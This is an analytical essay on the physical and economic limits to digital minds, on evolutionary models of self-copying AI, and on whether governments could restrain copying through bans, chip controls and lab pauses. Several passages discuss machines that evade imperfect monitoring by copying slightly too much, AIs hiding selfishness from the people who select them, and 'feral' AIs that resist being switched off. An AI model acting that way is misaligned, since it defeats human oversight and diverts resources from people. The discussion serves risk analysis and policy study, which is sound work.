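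Balbi and Lingam estimate that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 percent a year makes its planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years of starting to industrialise. An economy that doubled every year would do the same in about a decade. Even large errors in the ceilings would change these dates little, since a tenfold cut in waste heat would allow only 3.3 more doublings. The estimate of 44 years to reach the Sun's output is much less realistic, because builders would have to find the material and move it across the solar system without slowing down.

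### How much matter would think

Shulman doesn't say what share of the Earth's mass would be thinking, but his figures allow an estimate. If each of the 4 × 10^14 brain-equivalents in his budget weighs 1.4 kg, as a human brain does, together they weigh 5.6 × 10^14 kg, or about 1 part in 10^10 of the Earth's mass. That is about 50,000 times the share that human brains make up today. Spread evenly over land and sea, this mass would come to 1.1 kg per square metre.

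Nobody knows what a mind would weigh or how much power it would need on future hardware. The table varies both.

| Power available | Each mind uses | Each mind weighs | Number of minds | Their mass relative to the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's budget | 20 watts | 1.4 kg | 4 × 10^14 | 1 part in 10^10 |
| Shulman's budget | 1,000 watts | 10 kg | 8 × 10^12 | 1 part in 10^11 |
| Shulman's budget | 20 watts | 1,000 kg | 4 × 10^14 | 7 parts in 10^8 |
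| Shulman's budget | 0.02 watts | 1.4 kg | 4 × 10^17 | 1 part in 10^7 |
| The Sun's whole output | 20 watts | 1.4 kg | 2 × 10^25 | nearly 5 Earths |

If the whole Earth were turned into 1.4 kg minds on Shulman's power budget, each mind would have to run on about two billionths of a watt. Almost all the planet's matter would therefore stay unintelligent. Even the solar panels would probably outweigh the minds they powered, by about two to one if the panels weighed 10 kg per square metre.

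The big change would be in who uses the energy. In Shulman's budget, minds would use 4 percent of the sunlight, up from less than a millionth today, and could use nearly all the power that civilisation generates.

Farther out, matter could run short before energy does. Enough brain-equivalents to use the Sun's whole output would weigh more than twice as much as the four rocky planets. That is only about 1 percent of the mass of all eight planets, but most of that mass is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. The lighter computers in the table's second row would need only about two thirds of Earth's mass to use the same energy.

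### Why fast growth must be brief

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, showed that even today's growth rate can't last long by cosmic standards. If the economy doubled every fifteen years for ten thousand years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, adds that at that rate each atom would have to support one such person after three thousand years, or after two centuries if the economy doubled every year.

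Computing has limits as well. Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer can't do more than about 10^51 operations a second. A computer that starts at 10^10 and doubles its speed every two years would reach that limit in roughly 250 years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman allowed for expansion into space at the speed of light and still found that such doublings must end within 600 years. Better hardware could raise the limits on the number of minds, since halving the energy each mind needs makes room for twice as many, but it can't do so forever.

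Settling other star systems wouldn't keep exponential growth going either. A reader of Forethought's article on the industrial explosion pointed out that territory can grow at most with the cube of time, while reproduction can be exponential. After t years, the volume of a sphere expanding at constant speed grows by a fraction 3/t per year. Even if the sphere expands at the speed of light, its growth rate falls to 1 percent a year after three centuries and 0.1 percent after three thousand years.

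The researcher Caspar Oesterheld reminded Vinding that people have been wrong before about limits that seemed solid. Vinding replies that those predictions concerned resources like food and minerals, where people found ways around the shortages, whereas these limits rest on well-tested physics. He allows a small chance that the physics is wrong. Even if it is right, economic value might not have to grow in step with atoms and energy, since people might pay more and more for better arrangements of the same atoms. That would weaken Hanson's argument about wealth, but it matters much less for the number of minds, since each mind needs some matter and energy.

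Vinding concludes that the fastest growth in history probably falls within a couple of centuries of the present, and that this peak may already have passed. World output grew by about 6 percent a year in 1965 and by about 3 percent a year when he wrote, although the economy had doubled three times in between. The economist Wim Naudé expects growth to stop, probably in far less than 400 years. We can't infer from physical limits whether output will double every year for a while before then. If it does, the change from few minds to many would be very short compared with the crowded period that could follow.

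### What each mind would have left

In that crowded period, each mind's income would depend on whether resources or the number of minds could grow faster. At the Earth's heat limit, resources would hardly grow. In space they would grow by less than 1 percent a year after the first few centuries, while the number of minds could double within a year. Unless something stopped the copying, the number of minds would catch up with resources and income per mind would fall towards the cost of upkeep, as the wages of Hanson's lawyers fell towards their running cost. Economists call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food runs short.

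Hanson applied the idea to all minds in a 2009 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. At the time, the median person lived on about five times a subsistence income. Hanson predicted that incomes must eventually fall, either because "we may learn to make people much faster" or because economic growth slows below the rate at which populations can grow (quoted in Econlib 2009).

Most people today would refuse to make copies of themselves that had to live at subsistence level. Hanson accepted this in *If Uploads Come First*, but expected the population's values to change as the willing minority multiplied. If two families of copies start at the same size, and one doubles each round while the other grows 1.9-fold, the first outnumbers the second by ten to one after 45 rounds. With human generations of 25 years, that takes eleven centuries, and laws and customs may change many times before then.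 Minds that copied themselves yearly would get there in 45 years. Lenders could speed this up further by seeking out the few capable people with the most extreme values, who would be the most likely to repay their loans.

Hanson expects the winners to be those who get the best long-term return, whether from new copies, new skills or rest. Families that copied themselves just for the pleasure of having more copies would grow at first, then lose out because they had invested badly. The winners would give up pleasures that did nothing for their productivity, and many would come to see the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. They would have few children, since a copy of a trained adult would nearly always be a better investment.

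*Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), a reply to Hanson, suggests that culture might escape this pressure by changing faster than genes can. But it also raises a good objection, that computerised minds might reproduce very quickly and evolve as fast as culture does. Hanson adds that copies inherit their values far more reliably than children do, so culture would have less chance to change those values.

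The owners of a scarce resource could be rich even if minds had nothing left after paying for their upkeep. Suppose a mind's work brings in $1 an hour, its hardware costs 20 cents an hour, and energy is the only thing in short supply. The owners of the energy could charge up to 80 cents for an hour of 20 watts, or $40 per kilowatt-hour. An equal share of Shulman's budget is a million watts, enough to run 50,000 minds, and its owner could collect $350 million a year from them.

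The investors who grow richer in Hanson's scenario are in a similar position. Their descendants would still hold a declining share of total wealth, and he described such a family as "a rich but marginalized lineage." Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that people who have few children become a smaller part of the population, but the number of their descendants need not fall as long as they replace themselves.

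People would have to own the resources first, and nobody owns most of them. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that most sunlight falls on oceans and Antarctica, and that no state owns the asteroids. These places are worth almost nothing today because using them costs too much. But a country whose machines doubled twelve times in a year would end the year with 4,096 times as many, and its robots might occupy the asteroids before a rival one year behind arrived. The rival could later match its technology and still be permanently poorer. In that case, an early start would do more than better minds to determine which minds prevailed.

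### Machines that favour their own kind

Hanson's minds compete by earning more than others do. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), machines can also spread by serving people slightly less well. Firms in the model combine hardware, which wears out after one round of production, with electricity, which is in fixed supply because natural resources are limited. The AI running on each machine divides the machine's output between new hardware and consumer goods. A machine of type h uses the first h units of its output to make new machines, copies its own software onto them, and turns the rest into consumer goods. People control only the electricity, so they can unplug a machine but can't reprogram it.

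Suppose output is 4H/(1 + H), where H is the amount of hardware and the supply of electricity is 1. With one unit of hardware, output is 2. One unit of output replaces the worn-out machines, and people consume the other, which is the most they could consume with any amount of hardware.

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines of type 1.1. Each gets the same electricity as a normal machine but makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.9 units of consumer goods. The normal machines just replace themselves, so the mutants' numbers grow by 10 percent a round relative to theirs. If one machine in a million was a mutant at the start, the mutants equal the normal machines in number after about 145 rounds. Types that make even more copies can then displace them. The process ends with three units of hardware and three units of output. Output is 50 percent higher than at the start, but all of it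 goes into replacing machines and none goes to people.

The outcome depends on how well buyers can tell the types of machine apart. If they can do so perfectly, the market can price machines that make too many copies at zero. A firm using such a machine would lose money on the extra copies, so it wouldn't supply the electricity to make them. An efficient economy can then be stable. If buyers can't tell the types apart at all, every machine sells for the same price. An efficient equilibrium still exists, but mutants can invade it, and the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people consume nothing.

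It might seem that fairly good monitoring would be enough. To test this, Ely and Szentes let buyers see how many copies a machine has made, plus a random error of at most a in either direction. As the worst case for a mutant, they assume that buyers destroy all its copies whenever the reading is too high to have come from a normal machine. The mutant's numbers then grow each round by a factor of at least

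h × G(1 + a − h)

where G gives the probability that the reading stays within the normal range. For a machine that makes only slightly too many copies, the chance of detection shrinks faster than the benefit of the extra copies. A small enough mutation therefore always spreads, however accurate the monitoring. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable equilibrium is the one with no human consumption.

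The spread can be extremely slow, however. Suppose errors never exceed 0.1, are most common near zero, and become steadily rarer towards the limits. The most successful mutant then makes 1 percent too many copies and gains about 0.5 percent a round, so its numbers double in about 140 rounds. If monitoring is ten times as accurate, doubling takes about 14,000 rounds, so accurate monitoring could delay the collapse for a very long time.

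The theorem also assumes that errors near the maximum are vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1 percent too many copies would have a 5 percent chance of being detected in each round, and buyers who destroyed the copies they caught would eliminate it.

Three other assumptions matter even more. The first is that machines pass on their own software, errors included, and nobody can correct it. The second is that buyers treat all readings within the normal range alike, even if one family of machines keeps producing high ones. The third is that no company or government pools the readings or recalls a faulty family. Dropping any of these would give people another way to stop a mutant.

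In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a related problem on the consumer side. If AI systems shop for people and all err in the same direction, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Firms would then have less reason to choose the machines that serve people best, even if they could identify those machines.

### Breeders and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich question whether AI systems would evolve like wild organisms. They are responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, some kinds survive and multiply more than others, and new systems inherit features of old ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to favour selfish, power-seeking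 AIs.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Selection therefore favours different traits depending on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, didn't evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Human control doesn't make AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army may want a lethal AI, but the danger would then come from what the makers wanted.

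They also ask where the variation would come from. Living cells make at most about one error for every 10^10 letters of DNA they copy, and natural selection acts on these errors. A company can check a digital copy bit by bit and make every copy from the same master file, so errors don't have to build up from one copy to the next. If all machines got their software this way, a mutant like the one in Ely and Szentes's model would leave no descendants.

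Exact copying doesn't remove all variation, because companies want their new models to differ from the old ones. AI already does some of the engineering on them. If an AI biased its successor slightly towards using more AI, the bias would be in the master file, and exact copying would preserve it. Ely and Szentes give AI that helps to train AI as one example of what their self-copying machines could represent. Their argument therefore applies better to how companies make new models than to how they copy existing ones.

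Boudry and Friederich don't think selection is blind just because AI systems are hard to understand. Breeders improved animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing anything about DNA, because they could see the results, though some experiments produced poisonous potatoes. This argument is good where faults are large enough to notice, but it doesn't apply to the mutants in Ely and Szentes's model, which spread because their faults are too small to detect reliably.

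Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulation, liability and public demand for safety have all helped. But plane crashes are easy to notice, whereas a customer might never notice that 1 percent of a factory's output went into unnecessary machines, and so would have little reason to switch suppliers.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a clever AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. But they argue that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain how natural selection made it selfish. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be gravely dangerous if they went "feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time, because selection could then favour systems that resist being switched off. Even so, they think highly intelligent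 AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

If makers stay in control, selection can still act on the makers. Companies that reinvest more of their income in computers will tend to own more of them, as Hanson's most careful investors would, and the minds they choose to run will become more common. Dog breeders have never had to compete in this way to fill the most land with dogs. The companies' minds could be perfectly obedient and still use energy that people would rather have kept for something else.

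## Whether people could keep the number of minds low

A government that wanted to save energy and land for people could limit how many digital minds companies run. Moravec expected such a limit to fail unless the whole world adopted it, and most people who expect an industrial explosion agree. If they are wrong, minds could stay rare even if every other premise of the argument is true.

### The pressure to permit copying

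Binder expects regulation to slow an automated economy, but he thinks stopping one would be very hard, because people could build it almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state, which would gain the wealth instead. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both banned them, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing them. Countries would always be tempted to break the ban, and Binder thinks someone would.

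The temptation is strong because growth compounds. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival produces four times as much, and keeps that ratio while both grow at the same rate. After ten years, it would produce about a thousand times as much as a country that never started. Binder adds that automatic factories need no defence workers, so a small state with them could field far more firepower than a populous state without them.

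Binder expects electricity production to take about four years to double for the first time, so a two-year lead would at first give a country less than twice its rival's supply. Rivals would therefore have a few years to copy the leader or stop it.

The number of countries that have to hold back also matters. Suppose every country able to build such an economy has a 1 percent chance of breaking the ban in a given decade, regardless of what the others do. With 190 such countries, the chance that none of them breaks it that decade is 15 percent. With five, it is 95 percent. Binder's argument is strong if almost anyone can build the machines, but much weaker while only a few countries can make the chips.

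### A game between two states

The argument fits a simple game. States A and B each decide whether to permit copying. Let g be the wealth a state gains by permitting it. Let a be the advantage in power that one state gains, and the other loses, when only one permits it. Let C be the harm that both suffer if either permits it, for example because people lose control of the machines. Compared with a world where both forbid copying, the results are:

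| | B forbids | B permits |
|---|---|---|
| A forbids | 0 for both | A gets −a − C, B gets g + a − C |
| A permits | A gets g + a − C, B gets −a − C | g − C for both |

If B permits copying, A does better by permitting it too, because the harm happens anyway. If B forbids it, A does better by permitting it only if g + a is larger than the harm, C. If g is 4 and a is 3, for example, the outcome depends on whether C is less than 7.

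| Shared harm C | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both permit, and each gains 3 |
| 5 | Both permit, and each loses 1 |
| 8 | Each forbids if it expects the other to forbid, and permits if it expects the other to permit |

At a harm of 1, neither state has a reason to want a ban. At a harm of 5, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer that both forbid copying, but each does better by permitting it whatever the other does. At a harm of 8, a state that trusts the other to forbid copying has no reason to permit it. Two states that share this fear can therefore keep a ban without penalties, but only if each believes that the other is equally afraid.

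When the harm is 5, a ban needs inspectors. A state that breaks the ban while the other state keeps it gains 2. If inspectors catch it with probability p and then impose a penalty F, the state expects to lose by breaking the ban once p × F is more than 2. The penalty must therefore be above 4 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and above 20 if they catch one in ten. A penalty of 20 is nearly three times the 7 that a state could gain in wealth and power together.

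Once one state openly permits copying, the other gains 7 by doing the same, so the expected penalty has to be three and a half times as large to deter it. Such a ban is metastable, meaning that it can survive some cheating but may collapse after one large open breach.

A single government or alliance stronger than any violator could end the competition to make more minds by setting a limit on their number and enforcing it. It could still run a fixed number of digital minds itself and use part of their output for inspections. It would also have time at first, because a hidden industry one thousandth the size of its own would need ten years to catch up, even if it doubled every year.

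Opponents of an enforced pause fear it would push the world towards totalitarian government. Supporters answer that governments already control nuclear material without a world dictatorship, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This answer works as long as a mind needs a large data centre. If a mind could run on a machine the size of a refrigerator, inspectors would have trouble finding it, as they would with the hidden ems that Hanson expected under a minimum wage.

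### Chips and data centres

At present, governments could apply limits at several points in the chip supply chain. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC needs to print them. Governments could slow the growth in the number of minds by rationing the output of these two companies, without having to search buildings. Chips also wear out. If factories stopped making them and a quarter of the remaining stock failed each year, the 44 million H100-equivalents of July 2026 would shrink to about 10 million in five years.

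Large data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines and cooling equipment, but inspecting only the largest would miss most of the world's AI computing. The very large sites that Epoch AI counted hold about a quarter of it.

Better software is a bigger problem for a limit on chips. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a stock of chips that shrinks by a quarter a year could still run 2.25 times as many minds each year as the year before. A group of minds that fills 100,000 chips today would fit on about 3,700 after three years. Governments that wanted to keep the number of minds low for long would have to limit research as well as hardware, and research is harder to detect.

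### Things societies have declined to do

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Thirty years later nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Dozens of countries forbid it, although the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration. As with digital minds, one willing laboratory anywhere could break the ban. But a human clone starts as a baby with none of the original's skills and takes as long to raise as any other child, so a country that allowed cloning would gain almost nothing over its neighbours. In the game, g and a are close to zero, so even a moderate moral objection is enough to deter countries from cloning people.

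Most Indian states restrict or forbid the slaughter of cows, which Hindus have held sacred for many centuries, including during food shortages. This suggests that a culture can protect something for a very long time even when its members could profit from using it. But Indians give up less by sparing cows than it might seem, because a family without land can graze a cow on other people's land, drink its milk and burn its dung as fuel. India also exports large amounts of buffalo meat.

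The more important difference is that a person who eats a cow gains only once. Kerala allows the slaughter of cattle, but this doesn't make it grow faster every year, so its neighbours are under no pressure to follow. A company that covered the same pasture with solar panels and robot factories could use the output to cover the next one. India's protection of cattle shows that restraint can last when breaking it brings no compounding advantage, but with digital minds, breaking it would bring one.

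Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because many countries that don't have them had strong military reasons to want them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Today nine do. The materials are hard to make and require large plants, many of which international inspectors visit. The United States also promised to defend its allies, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs. Governments could use the same methods on chip factories. But a bomb earns no money and can't build another bomb, and it would take fewer than nine countries to start an industrial explosion.

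Japan's experience supports Binder. In the 1630s its government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and restricted foreign trade to a few ports. The policy lasted more than two centuries and ended soon after a stronger country, the United States, sent steam warships in 1853 to demand entry. During that time the rest of the world grew by at most a few percent a year. An economy that doubled every year would open a comparable gap much sooner.

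### Low birth rates as a precedent

People in rich countries could feed far more children than their ancestors could, yet they have fewer. Being able to have more children evidently doesn't make people want them, and digital minds might feel the same way about copies. Hanson replies that a minority who do multiply eventually dominate.

The Amish, a religious community in North America with large families, are a human example of how a small group can grow large. They number about 400,000 and double about every twenty years. If that continued and their children stayed in the community, they would match the present population of the United States in about two centuries. Their customs could change in that time, as most people's did. A family of copies that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in only ten years, and each copy would start with the original's values.

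Birth rates are also a poor guide to the number of minds that companies own, because a company could make more minds simply to increase its profit. But governments can regulate copying more easily than births. Few people would accept a law that limited the size of Amish families, but a law that limited how many copies a company could run would be much like other business regulation.

### Delays at the AI companies in 2026

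By December 2026 AI companies had begun to slow some of their own work, but for safety rather than to keep the number of minds low. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better security and better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably does what its makers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called such a delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

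The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

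Amodei has also proposed a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after a company builds a significantly more capable model, the law would forbid it to use that model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
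|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland warns that all the estimates are very uncertain. The rule slows the feedback from better models to better research, so it has a larger effect than postponing one training run. Even so, five months is less than half the doubling time of an economy that doubles every year.

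Amodei and Lifland disagree about going further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that careful companies can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe the technology couldn't be made safe. In the game's terms, he thinks a is large and careful work can keep C small.

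Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. That plan makes sense when the shared harm is 8, because each side wants to do what the other does. It would fail if China's leaders believed the harm was 5, since they would gain by going ahead while the Americans waited.

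In an open letter, employees of the leading AI companies called for the ability to slow AI development, and OpenAI accepted in response that the world may at some point need to do so. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and eventually governments have to prepare in advance, because once a slowdown is urgent it will be too late to set one up well. The game supports this argument, because a state that can already inspect its rival doesn't have to guess what the rival is doing.

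### What governments have proposed and done

The strongest proposal in the United States would ban digital minds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any AI system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. This would ban an engineered AI able to do a skilled person's work, though the wording may not cover uploads. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

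The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere else, which a ban would need if Binder is right about competition. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

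The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. A company could meet these commitments and still double its stock of computers every few months. But the auditors could be useful later if governments wanted to know how many copies each company runs.

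Of these measures, only export limits on chips directly affect where large numbers of minds could run. American law already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to close that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

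Some chips get past these controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, or between 2 and 3 percent of the world's AI computing. At Carlsmith's figure and OpenAI's efficiency, they could run about 110,000 minds. This small share is enough to start a population, but the population could grow only if China bought, smuggled or made more chips.

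The new rule has also had a quick effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since it came out. But the controls limit China and not the United States, which increases the American lead and gives China a stronger reason to build its own chip factories. That could make a later agreement harder to reach. The controls could also make an agreement easier to enforce, because officials are learning to trace chips.

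### Delay and prevention

Even a long pause is different from keeping minds rare permanently. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it.

A ban that has the same small chance of failing every year will probably fail eventually. The table shows the chance that it survives.

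| Chance of failure each year | Lasts 14 years, to 2040 | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1% | 87% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A ban with a 1 percent risk of failing each year would probably delay the transition until 2040, but it would be unlikely to prevent it permanently. To keep minds rare for thousands of years, people would have to reduce the yearly risk over time. The risk could fall if the ban became a custom that hardly anyone wanted to break, as the protection of cows did for many Hindus. But it could also rise, since each improvement in chips or software would let a smaller group break the ban.

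A delay could also make the eventual transition faster. If governments stopped companies from building digital minds but let the stock of chips grow 3.4-fold a year, there would be about 450 times as many chips after five years. The first minds could then spread to all of them within days. Chip sales would probably grow more slowly under such a ban, because buyers want the chips in large part to run minds. A pause that also covered chip factories would avoid the problem.

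A delay could change who benefits, even if the number of minds eventually reached the same limit. A fourteen-year delay would give governments time to agree on who may use the sunlight over the oceans and the material in the asteroids before one country's machines could take them.
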